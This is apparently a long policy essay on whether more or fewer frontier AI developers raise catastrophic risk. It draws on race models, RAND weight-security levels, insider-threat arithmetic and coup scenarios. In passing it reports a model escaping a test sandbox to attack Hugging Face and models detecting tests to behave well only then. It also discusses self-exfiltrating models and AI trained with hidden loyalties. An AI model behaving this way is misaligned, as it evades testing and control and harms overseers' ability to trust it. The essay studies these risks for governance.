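A lab can cause harm through an honest mistake. Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, and publishing would do harm, worth −1 on a scale where zero is neutral. Each lab wants what is best for the world but misjudges the effect by a random error. If the errors are −0.6, +0.3, −1.1, +1.2 and +0.2, the labs' estimates are −1.6, −0.7, −2.1, +0.2 and −0.8. The average estimate is correct, and four of the five labs decide against publishing. But the lab that estimated +0.2 publishes the weights, making them available to everyone.

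*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. When each member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides for all. If errors in judging a step's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single lab will mistake a step with a true value of −1 for a good one 16% of the time. The chance that at least one lab does so is 29% with two labs, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. These figures use the earlier formula, but p is now the chance of an honest mistake in a single decision. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one of them, a grazier called Thomas Austin, to think that a few would do little harm.

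The unilateralist's curse applies most clearly to publishing weights, because a single developer can do it and nobody can undo it. It applies less to a training run, which the developer can stop. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem: when a good plan needs everyone's agreement, a single member who thinks it is bad can block it. A voluntary pause among all the frontier labs would need such agreement, so each added developer would make it harder to achieve.

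Labs can also reduce the risk without reducing their number. If the five labs in the example took a majority vote, three of them would have to make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. A single lab deciding alone gets it wrong 16% of the time, so five labs that vote are safer than one lab with no rivals, as long as their errors are independent. Labs that can't talk to each other can still each require a higher estimate before going ahead. On assumptions close to these, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds +1, which in the example would cut the chance of a wrong release from 50% to about 9%. Groups have shown this kind of restraint before. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar the next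 year and settled on guidelines.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection, that people wrongly think of the curse as an inherent flaw in agents. That seems right, because an actor who allows for the curse can avoid most of it. But a lab that stands to earn billions from a release has a strong incentive to set a low bar for releasing models, and the curse model leaves out self-interest.

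*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises another objection, based on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that a rule against acting alone might not have improved the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries wanted to stop them, and Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better. Also, a leaked report or a heretical book couldn't have killed millions of people by accident, so the good record of dissidents is weak evidence about acts that could.

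### What racing does to caution

So far p has stayed the same however many rivals a holder has, but in a race it might change with the number of rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c−s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

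The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains it as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is high, a team gives up only a small part of its score by being careful.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of rivals. It also raises the chance of disaster if the team wins, but with n equal teams, each wins only one time in n. So with more teams, the benefit of cutting safety stays the same while the expected harm from the cut shrinks. The teams settle at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if this is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80%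 for five.

What the teams know about each other changes the result. With enmity at 0.5, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer only when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, only the weak teams take risks. With five teams instead of two, the winner is less likely to be weak, so the danger falls. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once μ, the importance of capability, passes about 3.8.

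Today's labs are probably closest to the bottom row, where more teams always mean more danger. They release models and publish test scores, so each knows roughly how advanced the others are, although unreleased models make this less certain. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most useful thing anyone could do about the number of teams is to encourage mergers.

The model's weakest assumption is that only the winner matters, since today's five leading developers all sell products. Polborn drops this assumption and gets nearly the opposite result. In his model, every player ends up with a product and chooses how loosely to restrain it. Looser restraint helps a player win customers or wars, but if the loosest product crosses an unknown danger level, everyone dies.

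In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors. In one of his examples, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and small advantages usually decide the contest. His formula puts the risk at 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. The risk falls because, with more rivals, a player gains less chance of winning by relaxing safety a little, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for that player. These figures describe the safest outcome in which no player wants to change course. Another such outcome always exists, in which every player is as reckless as possible.

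This is a real objection to the simple formula, but a newcomer reduces the danger only if it is no keener to win than the existing players. The keenest player determines how reckless everyone is.

Polborn then co-wrote a paper with the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, firms might keep racing even when they expect the result to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The paper also has a finding that counts against restricting the labs' supply of chips. In a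 market with few firms, more resources per firm can make development safer because each firm has enough for both speed and safety.

The two models differ mainly in what a developer gives up for safety. In Polborn's earlier model, restraint only weakens the product. In the later one, it uses up staff and machines. The later assumption is closer to how labs work, since a cluster that is running safety tests isn't training the next model. But the later model's assumption of a fixed pool of resources is doubtful. Chips are scarce enough for a new developer to take them from existing ones, but a new investor's money might never have gone to any other lab.

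There is little evidence about real behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing a race game in pairs. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

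They then found that players copied each other's unsafe moves. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Players who fell behind also took more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions failed, the patterns need a fresh test. Every race also had two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding a third.

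Real labs face visible competitive pressure to relax safety measures, but they don't always give in to it. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that covers AI risk, notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. But OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all favour it.

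If racing does raise p, its effect multiplies with the effect of having more holders. Going from five holders to ten at a constant p of 0.1% raises the ten-year risk from 5% to 10%. If the extra competition also doubled p, the risk would reach 18%.

### Holders share their mistakes

The simple formula treats holders as independent, but they have a lot in common. They train similar networks by similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. They also depend on the same suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a supply chain in which a few firms dominate the design of AI chips, the machines that print them and the factories that make them.

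The number of holders matters less when they share risks. Suppose half of each holder's 0.1% comes from a flaw they all share, such as a training method that fails once models become capable enough. The ten-year risk is then 3% for five holders, 14% for 30 and 63% for 200. If the whole risk came from the shared flaw, it would be 1% for any number of holders. Polborn's model makes this last assumption, since all players face the same unknown danger level and a second player at the same level adds no risk.

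Nobody knows how much of the risk is shared. Some of it can't be, because each company decides for itself when to release a model and how closely to monitor its tests. If every leading model has the same flaw, no developer has a sound one to help repair the damage, a drawback that these percentages leave out.

### Defenders and outside researchers

A new holder might also make the others less dangerous, by building defences or by finding flaws that they missed. When the total risk is small, it is roughly N×p×T, so going from five holders to six lowers it only if everyone's p falls by more than a sixth. Going from five to ten would have to cut p by more than half. Those are demanding conditions, and there seems to be no estimate of how much an extra frontier developer contributes to defence.

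In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 podcast interview, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts hacking with biological weapons. Hackers reach soft targets first and work up to harder ones, which gives defenders warning and time to fix their software. A pathogen either spreads well enough to sustain a pandemic or it doesn't. Additional defenders would help a great deal against hacking, but much less against biological weapons. In both cases, defenders mainly need to use strong models, not train them.

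Konwinski's point about error correction is the better objection. If each independent group has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 41% with five groups and 96% with 30. A secretive lab whose staff all trained in the same places may count as little more than one group.

A closed group can miss things, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, when a model broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz was surprised that nobody had made sure the supposedly sealed test environment had no internet access, and that nobody then looked at it for a week. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated. Mowshowitz is fairly optimistic about outsiders in general, and thinks that if a lab passed off a dishonest model as honest, users would expose it in a day or so. But users would only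 catch faults they run into in ordinary use, not a model that behaves well until the stakes are high, and according to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test.

But outside researchers can examine a lab's models without training frontier models themselves, so the need to correct errors is mostly a reason to have more examiners, not more developers. Another developer does bring a few things that a university group can't: its own frontier model for comparison, experience of training at that scale, and a commercial motive to publicise a rival's failures. Mowshowitz suggests an antitrust waiver so that labs can test each other's models and make safety agreements. Such cooperation needs at least two developers, and three or four would be better, but a thirtieth would probably add little.

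Finding an error also does no good if the developer can ignore it. 80,000 Hours reports that the people who tested Astra told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

### One careless holder

The calculations so far assumed the same p for every holder. Suppose instead that nine of ten holders are careful, with a yearly chance of 0.01% each, and one is careless, with a chance of 1%. The ten-year risk is 10.4%, almost all of it from the careless holder. If eight careful holders dropped out, the risk would fall only to 9.7%, whereas if just the careless one dropped out, it would fall to 0.9%.

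A policy that limits only the number of developers could remove most of them and barely reduce the danger. It could even do harm if the careful developers left first because they took the warnings seriously.

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which holders are careless, and a larger group is more likely to include one. *To regulate or not* (2019), another mathematical study of AI races, found that more teams made unsafe development more likely to prevail, because a single team that always cuts corners wins the race. If each holder has a 5% chance of being careless, the chance of having at least one careless holder is 23% among five holders and 79% among 30. As long as outsiders can't identify the careless ones, limiting the number of holders is a crude but reasonable substitute for excluding them.

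Developers may be better placed to identify the most reckless among them. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers police each other through a mutual insurance company, which they would own as its policyholders. Each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to find the most reckless one. But membership would have to be compulsory, because a developer that expected the others to judge it harshly would have the most to gain by staying out.

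## Estimating the danger of theft and insiders

The risk formula counted only organisations that train their own frontier models. A limit of five holders achieves much less if a sixth organisation can steal a model from one of them, and the thief is unlikely to use it carefully. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals and run it where its developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

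### Why leaks defeat a limit on holders

A government that wanted few people to be able to train frontier models would probably control the chips. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, people can easily share them and still keep their own copies.

A thief who steals a model's weights can use all of its capabilities, though the theft doesn't give them the ability to train frontier models. Running a model also costs far less than training one. The American research institute RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

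Stealing training methods is a slower route to a frontier model than stealing the model itself, but it can give another developer the ability to train such models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that each year between 2012 and 2023, better methods roughly tripled what a unit of compute could achieve. At that rate, a developer that was a year behind and stole everything it lacked would need about a third as much compute for the same result. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei could then match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week instead of about 22 days. The methods would also improve the developer's later models, whereas a stolen model goes out of date. But a thief without chips, data and engineers could do little with the methods except sell them.

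Training methods are also harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage on servers that the lab controls, but a training method may fit in a few sentences, and everyone who uses it knows it. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

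### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND based its report on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level (SL) for each. The table lists these levels with the staff and budgets from RAND's attacker definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some of what the level adds |
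|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with little money but existing access | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
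| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

An operation of the fourth class costs at most $10 million, which is under 1% of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run of 2026. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. A government could target each of the five leading developers many times for less than the projected cost of that one training run.

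To reach SL5, a lab would have to keep its weights, except for copies serving customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world, under rules that stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. It would also have to write its own software or buy it from an extremely reliable supplier, and accept that broken systems might take longer to fix. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. Serving customers is a particular difficulty, since a lab earns its money by connecting its models to the internet.

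These levels organise expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Nobody has shown by experiment that a lab at SL4 would withstand the attacks SL4 is meant to stop.

### Where the leading labs stand

Labs publish little about their own security, so most assessments are outsiders' estimates. The most recent appears to be *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, which describes the frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The essay gives some details about Anthropic but no evidence for the overall rating. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 described one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. It also described limits on outgoing data. SL4 requires these limits to be enforced in hardware,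 but Anthropic enforces them in its network and not yet in hardware.

The same essay lists lapses that make a rating of SL3 look generous. In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application, and an unauthorised group used its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Neither incident involved stolen weights, according to the essay. But a contractor with access is an insider, and a lab at SL3 should be able to handle insiders.

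Other estimates are a little lower. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* puts OpenAI slightly above SL2 and says Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 is believable. It also says that Anthropic added an exclusion to its security standard just before the company had to meet it, presumably because it couldn't meet the old version. These estimates may be lower because they predate the spring essay and the labs have since improved, or the guesses may just differ.

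The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators. None of the indicators' titles mentions protecting weights from theft, though one on how companies treat risks may cover it in part.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at the labs assumed China had already got in. In his retelling, the staff said of China that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". This is hearsay from people he didn't name, and an intruder in a company's network may still be far from getting its weights. But the remark fits the estimates, because a lab at SL3 should stop a criminal gang but would probably fail against a determined state.

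### Five hundred insiders

Most of RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Even if each insider is very unlikely to betray a lab, the chance that at least one will can be high. Suppose a lab has 500 insiders, and each has a 0.1% chance in a given year of stealing the weights or helping someone else steal them. The chance that all 500 stay loyal that year is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one betrayal is about 39%.

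Now suppose that two people must approve every access to the weights, so that a lone betrayer can't act. The chance of exactly one betrayer is 500 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹⁹, or 30%, which leaves 9% for two or more. The same calculation for other numbers of insiders gives:

| People with access | At least one betrayer in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
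| 2,500 | 92% | 71% |

Two-person approval works best in a small group. Cutting access from 500 people to 30 makes it about 13 times less likely that the group includes at least one betrayer, but about 200 times less likely that it includes at least two, because the number of possible pairs shrinks much faster than the number of people.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the lab reduces access to "the low tens" of people, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Software that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it would narrow the disagreement, because most of them would no longer need direct access to the weights.

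The 9% overstates the danger in one way, because the two betrayers must also find each other. If there are exactly two among 500 people, and one of them sounds out colleagues at random, that person will approach about 250 on average before reaching the other. Any of those colleagues could report the approach to the security team.

But the calculation also assumes that people turn traitor independently, and they may not. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee has good reason to recruit a second, and could introduce the two to each other. A grievance, such as a military contract that many staff hate, could turn several people at once. The second approver might also be honest but busy and approve requests without reading them, in which case one traitor is enough.

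The 0.1% figure is also an assumption. Doubling it to 0.2% raises the chance of at least one betrayer among 500 people from 39% to 63%, and the chance of at least two from 9% to 26%.

Two-person approval protects training methods less well, because it only controls access to documents and systems, and a researcher who has read a document can remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include two-person approval at the fourth of their five levels of protection for training methods, but their main defence is to divide the work into compartments so that no single person knows everything. At the highest level, nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would be hard on researchers whose job is to combine ideas.

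Labs may also have to treat their own models as insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model in internal use could try to copy itself out of the lab. This became more plausible in 2026, when labs' agents reached external systems in several incidents. If a lab lets AI agents approve access, two copies of the same model shouldn't count as two people, because whatever fools one will probably fool the other.

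### How well secret projects have kept their secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the natural precedent for keeping a dangerous technology within a trusted group. Its laboratory at Los Alamos had guards, background checks and censored mail, but at least four people there passed information to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium design.

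This gives a very rough check on the 0.1%. If the laboratory's wartime work came to about 5,000 person-years, four spies make a yearly rate of about 0.08% per person. The 5,000 is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of two either way, which puts the rate between 0.04% and 0.16%. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only known spies, and historians didn't identify Seborer until 2019.

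Fuchs and Hall didn't know about each other, but Soviet intelligence knew about both and could compare their reports. A two-person rule relies on a spy agency being unlikely to have two insiders at the same place, as Soviet intelligence did at Los Alamos. Such a rule would have done little there anyway, because both men were allowed to know much of what they gave away.

For that reason, the Los Alamos precedent fits training methods better than weights. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, so a lab that controls its servers has a better chance of protecting its weights than Los Alamos had of protecting a bomb design. But weights would do more damage if they leaked. The Soviet Union needed reactors and plutonium before it could use what its spies had sent, and took about four years after the war to test a bomb. Someone who stole a model and had suitable chips could run it within days.

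The Los Alamos spies mostly acted out of political sympathy for the Soviet Union, then an American ally. AI researchers may be more likely to act for money or because they believe the public should have the model, and they often move between rival companies, taking what they know with them. A private company also can't open its employees' mail. The highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is close to wartime conditions, with travel restrictions, no remote work on the protected methods and living quarters on site. Secrets still leaked from Los Alamos, which had most of these restrictions.

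Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park did better, in a sense. Nearly 10,000 people worked there by the end of the war, and Germany never found out that they were reading its messages. But one of them, John Cairncross, was passing decrypted messages to the Soviet Union, which shows that a group can keep its secret from one adversary while leaking it to another.

More recent precedents aren't encouraging either. RAND notes that attackers have severely breached several American intelligence agencies, as well as Google and Microsoft. It also counts at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. These were a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

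### One project or several

If every lab is this exposed, it seems sensible to have fewer of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, gives the security arguments for and against a single project. The arguments in favor are that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any separate lab, and probably the best protection the US government can offer.

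With several labs, a thief can also choose the weakest. If each of five labs had a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, there would be a 41% chance of at least one theft. Merging the labs would make a theft more likely only if the merged project's yearly risk were above 41%, more than four times that of a single lab.

The reply is that a single project would be a much more attractive target. Forethought expects it to provoke more serious attacks, and possibly earlier ones, which would leave less time to build defences. In RAND's terms, a state that now targets each lab with one of its hundred or so standard operations might make the merged project one of its few top priorities. The attackers' maximum budget would then rise from $10 million to $1 billion. Five labs at SL4 facing standard operations could be safer than one project at SL4 facing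 a top-priority operation. A thief who got into the merged project would also find the best work of all five labs.

Merging projects doesn't necessarily reduce the number of insiders. Forethought points out that some security risks grow with the number of projects and others with the total number of people and buildings, so a big enough project could be harder to secure than several small ones.

Merging labs can raise the risk from insiders when sensitive actions need two people's approval. Suppose five labs have 500 insiders each, and each insider has the same 0.1% yearly chance of betrayal. The chance that at least one lab contains two betrayers is 38%. If the labs merge and all 2,500 people keep their access, the chance rises to 71%, because betrayers from different labs can now work together. The merged project would have to cut access to about 1,300 people to bring the chance back to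 38%. Cutting access to 500 people would lower it to 9%.

A merger would make insiders less dangerous only if the new project removed many people's access or kept its teams from seeing each other's work. Removing access protects the weights, but people who lose their jobs in the merger, some of whom will be angry, still know the training methods.

Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that more people would want to steal them, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. It adds that stronger defences would shut out many weaker attackers, so merging projects is more likely to stop a model from spreading widely than to keep it from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal it. The security case for merging is therefore stronger for someone who mainly fears terrorists with a stolen model than for someone who mainly fears China.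 Forethought leans against a single project overall, but because of its effect on the distribution of power rather than because of security.

Governments could also protect several labs without merging them, by supplying strong security or requiring it. Companies might well comply, since they would have a lot of money at stake. But a thief who would accept any frontier model could target the least secure lab, so the requirement would have to cover every lab, including new ones.

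Another Forethought proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, would apply something like two-person approval to governments. Several countries would found a joint project, encrypt its weights and each keep a part. If using the weights required every part, a thief would have to steal from every founder, and no single government could take the model for itself. But any founder could block the others by withholding its part. The encryption would also mainly protect weights in storage, since the project has to decrypt them somewhere to run the model, and the people operating those machines would be insiders too.

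## Estimating the danger of too few developers

Merging labs and giving fewer people access may protect a model from theft, but these measures also leave fewer people who could object if whoever controls the model misused it. This danger comes from a lab's chief executive, or from a president who can give orders to that executive. Until now, even dictators have needed the cooperation of thousands of people. If AI systems did those people's work, a small group could stay in power without their consent.

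Power is still fairly widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. But many people expect that within ten years the leading AI projects will be able to run millions of systems that are smarter and think many times faster than people. Whoever controls those systems could outgrow everyone else.

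### What other people's cooperation prevents

On 3 December 2024 Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many of them carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly. Lawmakers climbed over fences to get inside, and within three hours of the declaration they had voted to end martial law. Yoon commanded the army, but he didn't have enough soldiers who would use force against their own legislators.

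Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers need soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to administer them, and workers whose taxes fund the state. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, AI systems could do much of the officials' work, and the state could raise its money from data centers. Rulers would then have little reason to bargain with the population, even if elections continued. Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views.

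Governments that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent. They need little from taxpayers, and many are autocracies. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so AI revenue might do less harm where institutions are already strong. However, AI might replace soldiers and civil servants, which oil never did in Norway. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) is more pessimistic about democracies in general, arguing that they are a historical exception and that the unusual conditions that have sustained them may not last.

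People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes cheaper or better than people, decision-makers who keep people in their jobs will lose out to those who replace them. Adding developers wouldn't prevent this, and the extra competition might speed it up. The case against having too few developers therefore rests mostly on the risk that someone deliberately seizes power.

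### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, identifies three mechanisms that might enable a deliberate seizure of power: AI workers loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

The first mechanism removes the people who might refuse. Suppose an illegal order takes 1,000 people to carry out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing openly or warning the public. Someone will almost certainly do so. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people have to know about it, there is an 82% chance that all 20 will go along.

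AI workers could also be a better check than human ones, if their developers train them to refuse illegal orders no matter who gives them. An army of such systems might have refused Yoon's orders at once. But whoever controls the training can also train the models to stop refusing, so this protection depends on others being able to inspect how a developer trains its models.

A hidden loyalty is harder to catch. An insider, perhaps the chief executive, would train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally for everyone else. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass this loyalty to them. Customers, including the army, would install these models for ordinary reasons, and the insider could use them for his own ends later. Testers might not notice the loyalty in time, because a model that can tell when it is being tested, as Astra often could, can behave well until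 the test is over.

Buying AI models from several developers makes an army safer only if no single model can do decisive damage. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of shipping a model with a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. If one developer supplies the whole army, the chance that the army depends on a disloyal model is 1%. If five developers each supply a fifth of the army and a coup needs at least three of their models, the chance that enough models are disloyal is about one in 100,000, and those models would also have to be loyal to the same person. But if one disloyal model is enough for a coup, having five suppliers raises the chance to about 5%.

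A lab's leaders could abuse exclusive access even if their models aren't disloyal. They can use their best system before anyone outside has it, and could set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking or weapons design. Their opponents would have to plan with weaker systems or with none. Labs already restrict some models for good reasons, since a model that is very good at hacking is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the restriction also means that only a few people can use it.

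Protecting a lab from thieves can make it easier for the lab's leaders to plot in secret. If each insider could notice such a plot and has a 1% chance of exposing it, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 insiders will do so. Cutting access to 30 people, roughly the number some of RAND's experts wanted, lowers that chance to 26%. The cut makes theft by colluding insiders much less likely, but it also removes most of the potential whistleblowers. A lab could avoid some of that loss by letting more people see how it trains and uses its models without letting them copy the weights.

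### A 23% chance that fewer than 25 people take control

Few people have tried to quantify this danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

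The main parts of the estimate are:

| Route | nonplus's estimate |
|---|---|
| All routes together | About 23% |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | One of the two largest routes |
| All routes that involve only an AI company leader | About 8% together |

Subtracting the 8% leaves about 15% for all the other routes. More than half of the total risk involves a head of government. The estimate for company leaders acting alone is lower because, as nonplus argues, their own government could see their power growing and intervene. A head of government already commands the people who would have to intervene.

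The figures are one author's judgement, and their ranges are wide. They mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

Models like this are very sensitive to their inputs. To use invented numbers for a single route, if a company has a 40% chance of getting far ahead of its rivals, its leader then has a 25% chance of trying to seize power, and the attempt has a 40% chance of getting past the government, the combined chance is 4%. Raising each input by a third would make it 9.5%, and lowering each by a third would make it 1.2%. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell a 40% chance from a 53% one in cases like these. An equally well-informed author could have arrived at 10% or 40% overall.

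Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises this style of argument. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, have spent much of their careers on exaggerated environmental fears. They recommend examining the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind seemingly precise numbers, and they find that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones. This is a good reason to distrust the 23%, but it weakens the list of routes less, because a president pressuring a powerful company is a very old kind of risk.

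### Testing the assumptions

The 23% applies only if both conditions hold, so the overall probability is lower. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment if it does, would put the overall probability at about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 23%).

Those conditions also make it hard to compare the estimate with the danger of accidents. The 23% applies only if somebody has solved alignment, but a developer is most likely to lose control of its AI if nobody has. Solving alignment would also help a would-be dictator, who needs AI that obeys him. If alignment were unsolved, he would be relying on AI he couldn't trust, with few people left to monitor it, and he might end up handing power to it.

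The threshold of 25 people excludes a future controlled by 200 people, even though that would be an extreme oligarchy. It also excludes the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody needs to be in charge. An estimate that included these outcomes would have to be higher.

The 8% figure for company leaders is the most relevant to how far labs can be trusted, and it may be too low. A government can stop a company only if it notices what the company is doing, and hidden loyalties are designed to go unnoticed. OpenAI left the test behind the Hugging Face attack unchecked for a week, even though no one at the company was trying to hide anything. A government that relied on a company's models to analyse intelligence would be even less likely to notice what that company was doing.

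Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence becomes something like a world government, and tentatively prefers that a government lead such a project. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. If a private lab's AI obeyed the chief executive, the result would probably be a de facto autocracy. If the AI instead obeyed the company's governance rules, the chief executive might still outwit the board or collude with it.

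This contradicts nonplus less directly than it seems to. A company leader may be less likely than a president to win control of the future, but more dangerous if he does, because fewer institutions surround him. Someone choosing who should run a single project would care about how dangerous each leader would be in control, while someone forecasting outcomes would care more about how likely each is to win it.

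### What the number of developers would change

The 23% figure doesn't depend on how many developers there are, so it can't show by itself that there are too few. To use it for that, one has to judge which of the routes would become easier with fewer developers.

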